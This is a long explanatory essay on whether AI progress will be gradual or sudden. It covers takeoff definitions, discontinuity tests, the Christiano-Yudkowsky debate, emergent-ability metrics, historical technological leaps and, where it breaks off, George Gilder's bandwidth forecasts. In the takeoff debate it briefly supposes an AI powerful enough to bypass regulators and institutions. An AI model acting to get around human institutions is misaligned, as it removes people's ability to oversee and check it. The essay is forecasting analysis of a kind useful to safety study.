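# The pace of AI progress, gradual or sudden, and what past technology forecasts teach about it

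## What separates a gradual climb, a steep climb and a jump

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s at tasks such as reasoning, writing and programming, but researchers disagree about the shape of that improvement. Some describe a climb along existing trends, while others expect ability to leap far above them at some point. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, commonly picture a curve that turns almost vertical. Earlier technologies attracted similar forecasts. In the 1990s the American writer George Gilder predicted practically unlimited bandwidth, while forecasters of other technologies erred by expecting too little. Comparing AI with these cases requires separate terms for how smooth progress is, how fast it is and how soon it changes the world, because one doesn't determine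 the others.

AGI has no settled threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The study also shows how much forecasts depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines. Different framings of a single definition moved the answers by a further ten to fifteen years.

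Takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it will take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, as summarised by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so a "three-year takeoff" in one sense does not imply any particular length for the other.

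### Continuity, slope and acceleration

On a graph of a measure of AI ability against time, the slope is the ability gained per year, which forecasters sometimes call the capability gradient. Acceleration is a change in that slope. Continuity is separate from both. A line is continuous if a short enough step in time always brings only a small step in ability. Systems of every intermediate strength then exist, however briefly, between the weak and the strong.

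A climb can be continuous however steep it is. A quantity that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, but it still passes through every value on the way. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from 2020, calls this case continuous but fast and says people often confuse it with a true break. The essay also allows for a second kind of break, in which ability doesn't jump but its growth rate does, producing a kink in the graph.

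One reader of the essay doubted that the distinction describes anything real, arguing that every physical process is smooth at a fine enough scale, and that on an evolutionary timescale the whole path from pointed sticks to superintelligence is an instant. The essay's author replied that "continuous" here means continuing an existing trend, which makes the term more useful for prediction than for history. That reply seems right, and there is little alternative when working with AI data. Developers release models one at a time, so any graph of the best available model rises in steps, with a literal gap at every release.

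The doubling time of a quantity that grows by a constant percentage is the time it takes to become twice as large. At a yearly growth rate r, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate output doubles in about 23 years. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A quantity with a constant doubling time therefore forms a straight line on such a scale.

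On an ordinary linear scale, the same quantity curves upward until the line is almost vertical. It looks that steep partly because of where the graph stops. If the graph covered ten more doublings, the part that now looks steep would look flat, and a new steep part would appear at the right-hand edge, because exponential growth has no special moment at which it takes off.

### Two tests, tried on invented numbers

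AI Impacts decides whether an advance counts as a jump by measuring it in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* estimates that rate, calculates how many years the advance would have taken, and subtracts the years that actually passed. A difference of more than ten years is a substantial discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred is a large one. Because of the subtraction, a century's worth of progress that follows a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a jump of just over five years in the strength of chess programs in 2007. The group handles first appearances separately, since the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters.

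The second test comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by present standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate.

Here are three invented series, which can stand for scores on some measure of ability or for world output.

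| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual climb | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Steep climb | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 42 | 70 | 140 |
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 46 |

The jump series gains 24 points in its last year, up from 2 a year before. That is twelve years of progress in one, or an eleven-year discontinuity. The steep climb gains 70 points in the same year, but its growth was already accelerating. Its last point is only about one year ahead of the trend set by its average percentage growth since year 0. Even a straight line through the earlier points puts it only six years ahead, which is below the threshold.

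Whether a series counts as a jump depends on the curve one assumes. In the jump series, the discontinuity is eleven years with a linear fit but between four and five with an exponential one. AI Impacts' researchers use judgment in such cases. They treat a trend as linear if it does not bend upward, lean towards exponential when in doubt, and mark a discontinuity as robust only where the earlier trend was clear.

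If the numbers represent world output, the steep climb passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because output nearly triples between year 0 and year 4 and doesn't double within a single year until the end. The jump series fails the test, and the gradual climb never doubles fast enough for the test to apply.

If the columns of the table are relabelled as months, and output had been growing at its usual few percent a year beforehand, the steep climb multiplies output fourteenfold in seven months. No four-year doubling comes before it, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. There is still no discontinuity by the other test, because the last point is only about a month ahead of its trend on the percentage reading. The discontinuity test detects breaks from a trend, while Christiano's measures how abruptly the economy changes, so a smooth process can still count as a fast takeoff.

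A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense has little historical precedent. AI Impacts generalised his test by looking for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Even so, ordinary growth in AI could produce a fast takeoff. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until just before it accounts for most of it, and a comment on the post works through the arithmetic. Suppose AI can stand in for any worker, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 1 and let AI output triple every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, the total grew from about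 1.01 to 2, which is just short of doubling, and some growth in human output would make up the difference. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, the total nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff is slow. If AI output grows fourfold a year, the total rises by only half in those four years, and takeoff is fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases. The comment adds that people and AI may produce more together than they would separately, which would favour a slow takeoff.

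Forecasters have been close to evenly split. In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), a question on a public forecasting site, 221 people together gave the slow case a 57% chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, thinks the test measures the wrong thing. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argued that world output tends to follow its trend whatever happens in laboratories, because regulators and slow institutions hold back new technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, changes little. Output could therefore stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to bypass those institutions, with no four-year doubling as a warning.

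Yudkowsky also objects that people who search the record afterwards can always find a smooth precursor. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was already an almost critical reactor, but it produced almost no power. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, progress can look gradual in retrospect, once one knows which metric to graph. This does not show that AI will jump, but it does mean that a smooth technical curve gives limited reassurance about consequences unless someone chose the curve in advance and it tracks the ones people care about.

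### How a smooth change can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and that errors occur independently at each step and are never corrected. A system with reliability p per step completes the task with probability p²⁰. It succeeds 12% of the time at 90% reliability, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%, so a gain of nine percentage points in reliability per step takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding.

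Steady improvement alone can look like a jump when a score requires several things to go right together. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 40% and halves every year. Success on the 20-step task then rises, year by year, from 0.004% to 1%, 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and 88%. An observer who saw only these results would report two years of almost no progress, a sudden burst and then a slowdown, even though the error rate halved steadily. Longer tasks delay the burst. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task still fails nearly two times in three. Real systems can notice and repair their mistakes, which softens the effect, and their errors often come in clusters.

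A dispute about language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, centred on the same mechanism. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they called an ability emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that many readers took the finding as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do.

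In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be a mirage. Exact-match scoring, one of the metrics they blamed, gives credit only for a perfect answer. On a twenty-digit sum, a model that gets nineteen digits right scores the same zero as one that gets none, so the result behaves like the 20-step task. When they used measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer or the number of characters one would have to change to correct it, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They objected to inferring from a jump in an all-or-nothing score that something unpredictable had happened in the model. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes, they did not say that such scores are illegitimate.

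Later work offers some support for both sides. On the smooth side, researchers built PassUntil, which measures a model's chance of solving each problem finely enough to detect very small chances, and used small models to predict the success of larger ones. The DataDecide project trained models of fourteen sizes on twenty-five bodies of text to test whether small runs can guide the choice of training data for big ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that partial-credit measures made five standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target run's computing power.

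*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), however, notes that smooth curves have been shown for only some of the disputed abilities and that other studies question how general the result is. Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used scores that gave partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt transitions in very small models too, which suggests that the effect does not require large scale.

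An ability can appear suddenly when loss reaches a tipping point, even though loss itself falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power. Once someone has located the tipping point, others can forecast when a model will reach it, but locating it beforehand is harder. Before anyone claims a real jump, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, comparing problems of equal difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples from them, and looking inside the model for quantities that moved before the visible change. A jump that still appears after these checks is much stronger evidence of a sudden change than a steep line on a benchmark chart.

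A metric artefact can still matter in practice. Someone who delegates whole 20-step tasks gets almost nothing from a system that completes 12% of them and a great deal from one that completes 82%. The jump in usefulness is real for that person, even if the developer expected a smooth improvement.

### The missing unit

The same models can be scored with partial credit or as pass-or-fail. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither method shows their true ability, because ability has no natural unit.

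Lewis starts with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so differences in Celsius are meaningful. But the zero is arbitrary, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The Kelvin scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful too. Claims about the speed of AI progress require a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, and claims of exponential improvement also require meaningful ratios. Benchmark scores have both properties as measures of test performance, but not as measures of the underlying ability. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better.

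The same gain in score can add more practical ability at the high end of the scale or at the low end, depending on the task. Nearly all of an autopilot's usefulness may come from the last fraction of a percent of reliability. But a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs might be transformative at any success rate above zero, with further gains mattering less.

Two popular summaries of AI progress show how the choice of vertical axis changes the shape of a graph. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, the length of task a model can complete, grows exponentially. Lewis holds that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis transformed. If the time horizon were a direct measure of ability, the single upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes,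 to Opus 4.6, at 719, would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis concedes that this example is somewhat unfair, since the gap is much smaller at a stricter standard of success, but other pairs of models give similar results.

The same difficulty applies to any measure that always rises, however unevenly. Its axis can be rescaled, without changing the order of any two values, so that the graph becomes a straight line. This can turn the steep climb in the table into a gradual one, and the jump too. Slope and acceleration therefore depend on the choice of axis as well as on the series. Expressing a discontinuity in years removes the measure's units, but the result still depends on the axis, which is why the discontinuity in the jump series was eleven years on one assumption and fewer than five on another.

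Games come closest to having a proper unit of ability. Chess ratings rest on a model in which doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, and skill at a game is nearly the same thing as winning it. Most work is unlike a game, so a program that beats another at coding contests 999 times in 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at writing software. Lewis leaves open that measurement of AI may develop as measurement of temperature did, which began with crude and inconsistent thermometers and acquired a true scale once theory improved. He also allows some rough comparisons of size without a unit. For example, most people would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States.

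Several kinds of claim about AI progress stay true however the capability axis is stretched, as long as the stretching preserves order. They include claims about which of two models is better on a given test, when AI first matches a typical professional at a given job, and how long a rival takes to reach the leader's level. The time between two named levels also stays the same, for example from the first program that beats an amateur to the first that beats the world champion. Davidson's takeoff is an interval of this kind, measured in calendar time between two thresholds.

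Quantities with units of their own also avoid the problem. Christiano's test uses one of them, economic output, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress for that reason. But output also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology and what customers will pay for it. A forecast of vertical progress in ability itself must instead name two levels and the time between them. For example, evidence could refute the forecast "from the level of a junior programmer to that of the best in the world within a month" whatever axis is used.

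## How often technologies have leapt ahead of their trend

Extending a trend is a sensible way to forecast AI only if the trend is unlikely to break. People who expect no break usually argue from history. They say a large leap in AI is unlikely because most technologies improved in many small steps, and whenever a large gain was easy to achieve, competitors had a motive to take part of it early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the economist Robin Hanson defended a similar gradual view against Yudkowsky in 2008, comparing AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In Christiano's later version, the change takes years rather than decades.

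Technologies are likely to improve in small steps because they usually work to some degree without all of their parts. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, someone who can do a thing well in a year can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Guns as a whole improved smoothly, even though individual components appeared quite suddenly. The earliest guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later.

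Competition could have the same effect. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, imagines a range of possible projects that all get a little cheaper every year. If a project is a bargain this year, it was already a good deal last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technology could still arrive suddenly, but only at great expense. In the essay that he and Yudkowsky later debated, Christiano applies the idea to AI. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits.

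### The search for leaps

The main evidence on how often technologies leap ahead of their trend comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. Its researchers collected candidate leaps from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty. For each candidate, they looked for historical data on a related measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

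The researchers found 88 advances that were more than ten years ahead of their trend, and 39 of those were more than a century ahead. Most of the 88 were unconvincing because the earlier trend was too short or too noisy to show where the next point should have fallen. The researchers judged only 20 to be robust, and 14 of those were more than a century ahead. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can break several trends.

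| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
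| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports at least one large and robust leap in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. Such leaps occurred about once per thousand years of trend, but on average they supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concludes that large leaps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

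### Two leaps, and an invention that stayed on trend

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this measure, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, scored around 4,500, about eleven more doublings, or some 5,500 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits the trend more carefully and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years, and still over 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

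Nuclear weapons show no clear leap in cost. In 2014 dollars, producing one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. With the cost of development and factories included, the nine bombs made by 1946 averaged $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb, and because delivery is left out. One aircraft could carry a nuclear bomb, but delivering the same explosive power in small bombs took many aircraft. Grace notes that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs, so there might be a leap if delivery costs were included.

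Grace argues that the bomb doesn't fit the competition argument, even though the sudden gain came at a huge price. Nobody had considered a nuclear programme a few years earlier and decided that it wasn't yet worth the money, because even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that people discovered the possibility only after the bomb was already worth building. Competition can smooth out the gains from opportunities that people know about, but it can do little to smooth out the gains from a discovery that comes late.

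The jump in Atlantic crossing speed in 1919 had a different cause. Passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Their modified bomber took around 16 hours, flying at about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could set an Atlantic speed record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, and by then planes had been getting faster for sixteen years.

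Someone who followed the separate trends could have anticipated a leap like this. Grace argues this about the intercontinental missile, which coasts for most of its flight and so must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft on the route in 1945 flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have forecast it.

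AI Impacts found no leap from penicillin. Syphilis was one of the drug's main early uses, but neither cases nor deaths in the United States ran as much as ten years ahead of trend. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. Treatment was already improving very quickly. The previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it, though it was terrible to take. Shortly before that drug, doctors were still relying on mercury and had begun to infect patients with malaria on purpose. Penicillin probably helped most by reducing the overall burden of treatment, but the researchers found no good figures for that.

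Several other celebrated advances were close to their trends. AlexNet, the neural network that won a prominent image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, although the contest had just two years of earlier results to set a trend. The capacity of transatlantic cables grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead in 1793, but the sparse records suggest that two obscure earlier gins made much bigger jumps.

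### What the leaps had in common

Most leaps were in qualities other than a product's main purpose. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as "product features", such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and these contained 73 of the 88 leaps. That is an average of 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends tracked something close to a product's actual purpose. They had two leaps in total, and neither was as large as a century of progress at the previous rate.

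The ship *Great Eastern* shows that a product feature can leap ahead of its trend without much benefit to anyone. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. Its cargo holds never filled, it lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was meant to frighten Parisians. Cases like these suggest that competition smooths progress mainly in the features people care about, though six trends are too few to establish this.

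Thresholds were another common feature. Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, which a method of travel can't do until it can make the whole crossing. The bomb also depended on a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass, but AI Impacts doubts that this explains the size of its leap. A more likely explanation is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The bomb and the superconductor both came from surprising discoveries in basic science made not long before.

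Leaps also tended to accompany a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a leap. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a leap should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

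### How much depends on the measure and the sample

The 400-year lead of the *Great Eastern* depends on assuming that ships grow linearly or exponentially. The Royal Navy's largest warships, which AI Impacts used as the baseline, followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the warships themselves show no leaps. The ship's lead was nearly the largest possible, because the curve had only about that long left before it reached infinity.

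The size of the telegraph's leap depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts measured the time to send 140 characters and found a leap equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. The result also depends on the period used to calculate the trend. Land speed records show no leap of ten years or more when compared with the average rate over their whole history, but they show several when compared with the trend over shorter periods of steady progress.

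The other weakness is that AI Impacts chose its sample by looking for leaps where it expected to find them, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably didn't have leaps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had shown a leap, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the leaps were big, or 24% of the sample. If closer study confirmed a third of those twelve as large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

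Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and personal judgment, and admits that someone interested in leaps may see too many of them. But Sempere also thinks AI Impacts excludes real leaps with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, because it requires a clear earlier trend.

One reader of Sempere's post considered the survey nearly useless, sharing Yudkowsky's suspicion that hindsight can make anything look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The reader argued that it would be better to ask whether the people affected had time to react, since European progress in large ships was hardly gradual to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the survey hadn't used hindsight to make leaps look gradual. It counted radar as a leap, for example, although engineers in the Second World War went through several steadily improving versions. The reader's test does capture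 something that a technical trend misses, because a few specialists may watch a number climb for years while everyone else is taken by surprise.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky's main objection is that having most of a technology may not produce even a small part of its effect. If it did, he argues, some forerunner of Amazon with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas should be worth a tenth as much as Amazon today, and he knows of none. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

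In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation grew into an industry in the process, with many people making small improvements. Few people had worked on flight beforehand because the first working aeroplane was worth so little. He thinks inventions of this kind can be sudden but start small. He challenged Yudkowsky to name any technology other than nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expects from AI.

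Yudkowsky thought this reasoning could also explain away the atomic bomb, since the bomb arguably didn't change the outcome of the war. Christiano replied that the bomb is a more extreme case than almost any other technology, but less extreme than what Yudkowsky expects of AI. He added that it came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

The history of flight supports Christiano on what happened after the aeroplane was invented. Between 1903 and 1976, airspeed records jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend only once, by 19 years in 1956. The history supports Yudkowsky on the invention itself, because little came between gliders and powered aeroplanes. The two disagree about whether the first general AI would be as feeble as the Wright Flyer, and the example of flight can't settle that.

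Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the board game Go, where Christiano conceded a sizeable leap. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year. The best system from the AI company DeepMind then reached about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, he put the lead at about ten years. He attributes it to how little anyone had invested in Go before, and expects AI progress to become smoother as the field grows. Yudkowsky answered that Go looks predictable only in retrospect, and that he didn't recall researchers announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to beat the professionals.

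### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's most important precedent for a sudden leap comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago and have similar brains, but only humans build spaceships. If a modest change to the brain could make that much difference, a modest change to an AI might also greatly increase what it can do.

Christiano replies that evolution selected for reproductive success rather than usefulness, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly once it happens to become advantageous. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky doesn't think the aim matters. He argues that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so the existence of humans proves that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can open up many new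 fields at once. Developers could come across a similar addition whatever their aim. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, calls the arguments quite speculative and ends with only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

They then argued about how the brain had changed. Christiano believes the change was mainly in size, along with improvements of the kind already under way in other primates. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, which suggests that the process began long before humans. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have reached human-level intelligence first, so our ancestors must have had better mental "algorithms".

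Ajeya Cotra, who also studies AI forecasting, pointed out that this shows an improvement between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his argument didn't require a major innovation after the human and chimpanzee lines split, though he still expected many genetic changes to brain circuitry in that period. This weakens the precedent considerably, because if the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had most of the crucial improvements, the human case looks more like an existing design growing than a new one arriving.

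That would still not explain the gulf in achievements. In a later conversation among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the investor Jaan Tallinn summed up the gradualist answer: human brains reached a threshold at which culture could accumulate, and people eventually built spaceships because of that accumulated culture. But on this account, smooth growth in brains still led to a much more abrupt change in what humans could do once they crossed the threshold, and Yudkowsky is chiefly worried about abrupt changes in capability.

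### What a base rate can say about AI

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same conversation, doubts that the history of technology is relevant at all. Someone in 1800 who learned that new physics would one day make city-destroying bombs possible could have inferred almost nothing about their power from the history of boats and buildings. He argues that what people find impressive has no bearing on physics, and that the effect of the first general AI will depend on how general intelligence works. In his view, the relevant precedent is humans, who have already taken over the world once.

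The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah would start from the base rate. If one technology in twenty has leapt suddenly ahead of its trend, he would give AI about a 5% chance of doing so and then adjust for anything distinctive about it. A completely new physical principle would justify a large adjustment, but he sees nothing comparable in AI, which he expects to reach human level by scaling up existing methods. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, adds that history can also show how rare great leaps of insight are and whether forecasters tend to exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones.

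Shah's procedure seems better because it takes the details of AI into account without discarding the evidence from other technologies. But the starting figure doesn't constrain the answer very much. Sempere began with a chance of about 10% that a technology makes a large and robust leap at some point in its history, then raised it to 30% for AI, partly because of the language model GPT-3. Sempere acknowledged having no principled method for making that change.

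A base rate is most useful when someone predicts a leap in one named measure. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a large and robust leap within twenty years is about 2%, so the prediction needs a specific reason, such as a threshold or a neglected field. Across forty independent measures, the chance that at least one leaps in that time rises to about 55%. Real measures of AI are not independent, which lowers the figure, but an occasional leap somewhere in AI would not be surprising and would be weak evidence about the other measures.

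The base rate is also hard to transfer because many measures of AI improve so quickly. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year leap is a thousandfold gain, and a hundred-year leap multiplies it by about 10³⁰. An overnight hundredfold gain would be less than seven years ahead of trend and wouldn't count as a moderate leap. The rarity of large leaps in bridges and explosives is therefore little reason to rule out a gain in AI that most people would call sudden. People also did the research behind every technology in these samples, whereas AI may come to do much of its own. Sempere allows that the historical rates might then no longer apply.

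## George Gilder's bandwidth forecasts and the telecom crash

Optical communication improved very quickly in the 1990s, as even the boom's critics agreed. The decade is a useful precedent for AI because George Gilder identified this steep trend early and got much of it right, but most of the conclusions he drew from it about business and daily life were wrong.

Gilder had no scientific training and had made his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a bestselling defence of entrepreneurs, before he turned to technology. *The Madness of King George*, a magazine profile (Rivlin 2002), describes how he then spent about five years learning physics, partly under Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. Mead advised him to "listen to the technology", and Gilder made this his method of forecasting.

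### Many wavelengths on one fibre

An optical fibre is a thread of glass, about as thin as a hair, that carries data as pulses of light. Bandwidth is strictly the range of frequencies a channel can carry, measured in hertz, but people also use the word for how many bits it can carry per second. In *Into the Fibersphere*, Gilder (1993) estimated that a single fibre had a bandwidth of about 25,000 gigahertz in each of three bands, and that it could carry more than two thousand times as much information as all the radio and microwave frequencies then in use.

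Telephone companies used a tiny fraction of this capacity. They sent essentially one frequency of light down each fibre, and the electronics at the ends could switch only about 2.5 billion times a second. Light also fades with distance, so equipment along the route had to turn the signal into electricity, strengthen it and turn it back into light, which it could do only as fast as its transistors allowed.

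Two inventions got around this bottleneck. The first, wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), sends many colours of light down one fibre, each with its own stream of data. Sixteen wavelengths, each carrying 2.5 gigabits per second, provide a total of 40 gigabits per second without faster electronics. The second was an amplifier made from a short stretch of fibre containing the rare-earth metal erbium. Powered by a cheap laser, the erbium strengthens passing light without converting it to an electrical signal. One such amplifier handles scores of wavelengths at once, whereas Gilder (1997), in *Fiber Keeps Its Promise*, notes that the older kind needed nine power-hungry chips for each wavelength.

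Many experts doubted that this would work commercially. Engineers at Bellcore, the regional telephone companies' laboratory, told Gilder that electronic switching was advancing faster than optics and that tuning to one of many frequencies on a fibre would be no simpler than existing methods. Gilder was closer to the truth. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* dates the first WDM systems on the market to 1996, when the equipment maker Ciena was already fitting 16 channels onto a fibre.

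Gilder expected the economy to reorganise around abundant bandwidth. Steam engines had made physical force cheap, and microchips had made transistors so cheap that engineers who wasted them did better than those who saved them. He predicted that fibre would make communication cheap too, and that businesses would have to learn to waste bandwidth.

### The law of the telecosm

"Telecosm" was Gilder's name for the merger of fibre optics and other new technologies with existing telecommunications. His "law of the telecosm" changed several times. In 1997 he wrote that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for 25 years, multiplying it by about 850 billion. In 1998 he said that the world's supply of bandwidth would double every four months, and by the middle of 2000 he had revised this to six months. Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google and an admirer of Gilder,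 told Rivlin that the true figure was about twelve months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilder, 1998 | 4 months | 8 times | 262,144 times |
| Gilder, 2000 | 6 months | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| Gilder, 1997 | 7.6 months | 3 times | 729 times |
| Schmidt, 2002 | 12 months | 2 times | 64 times |
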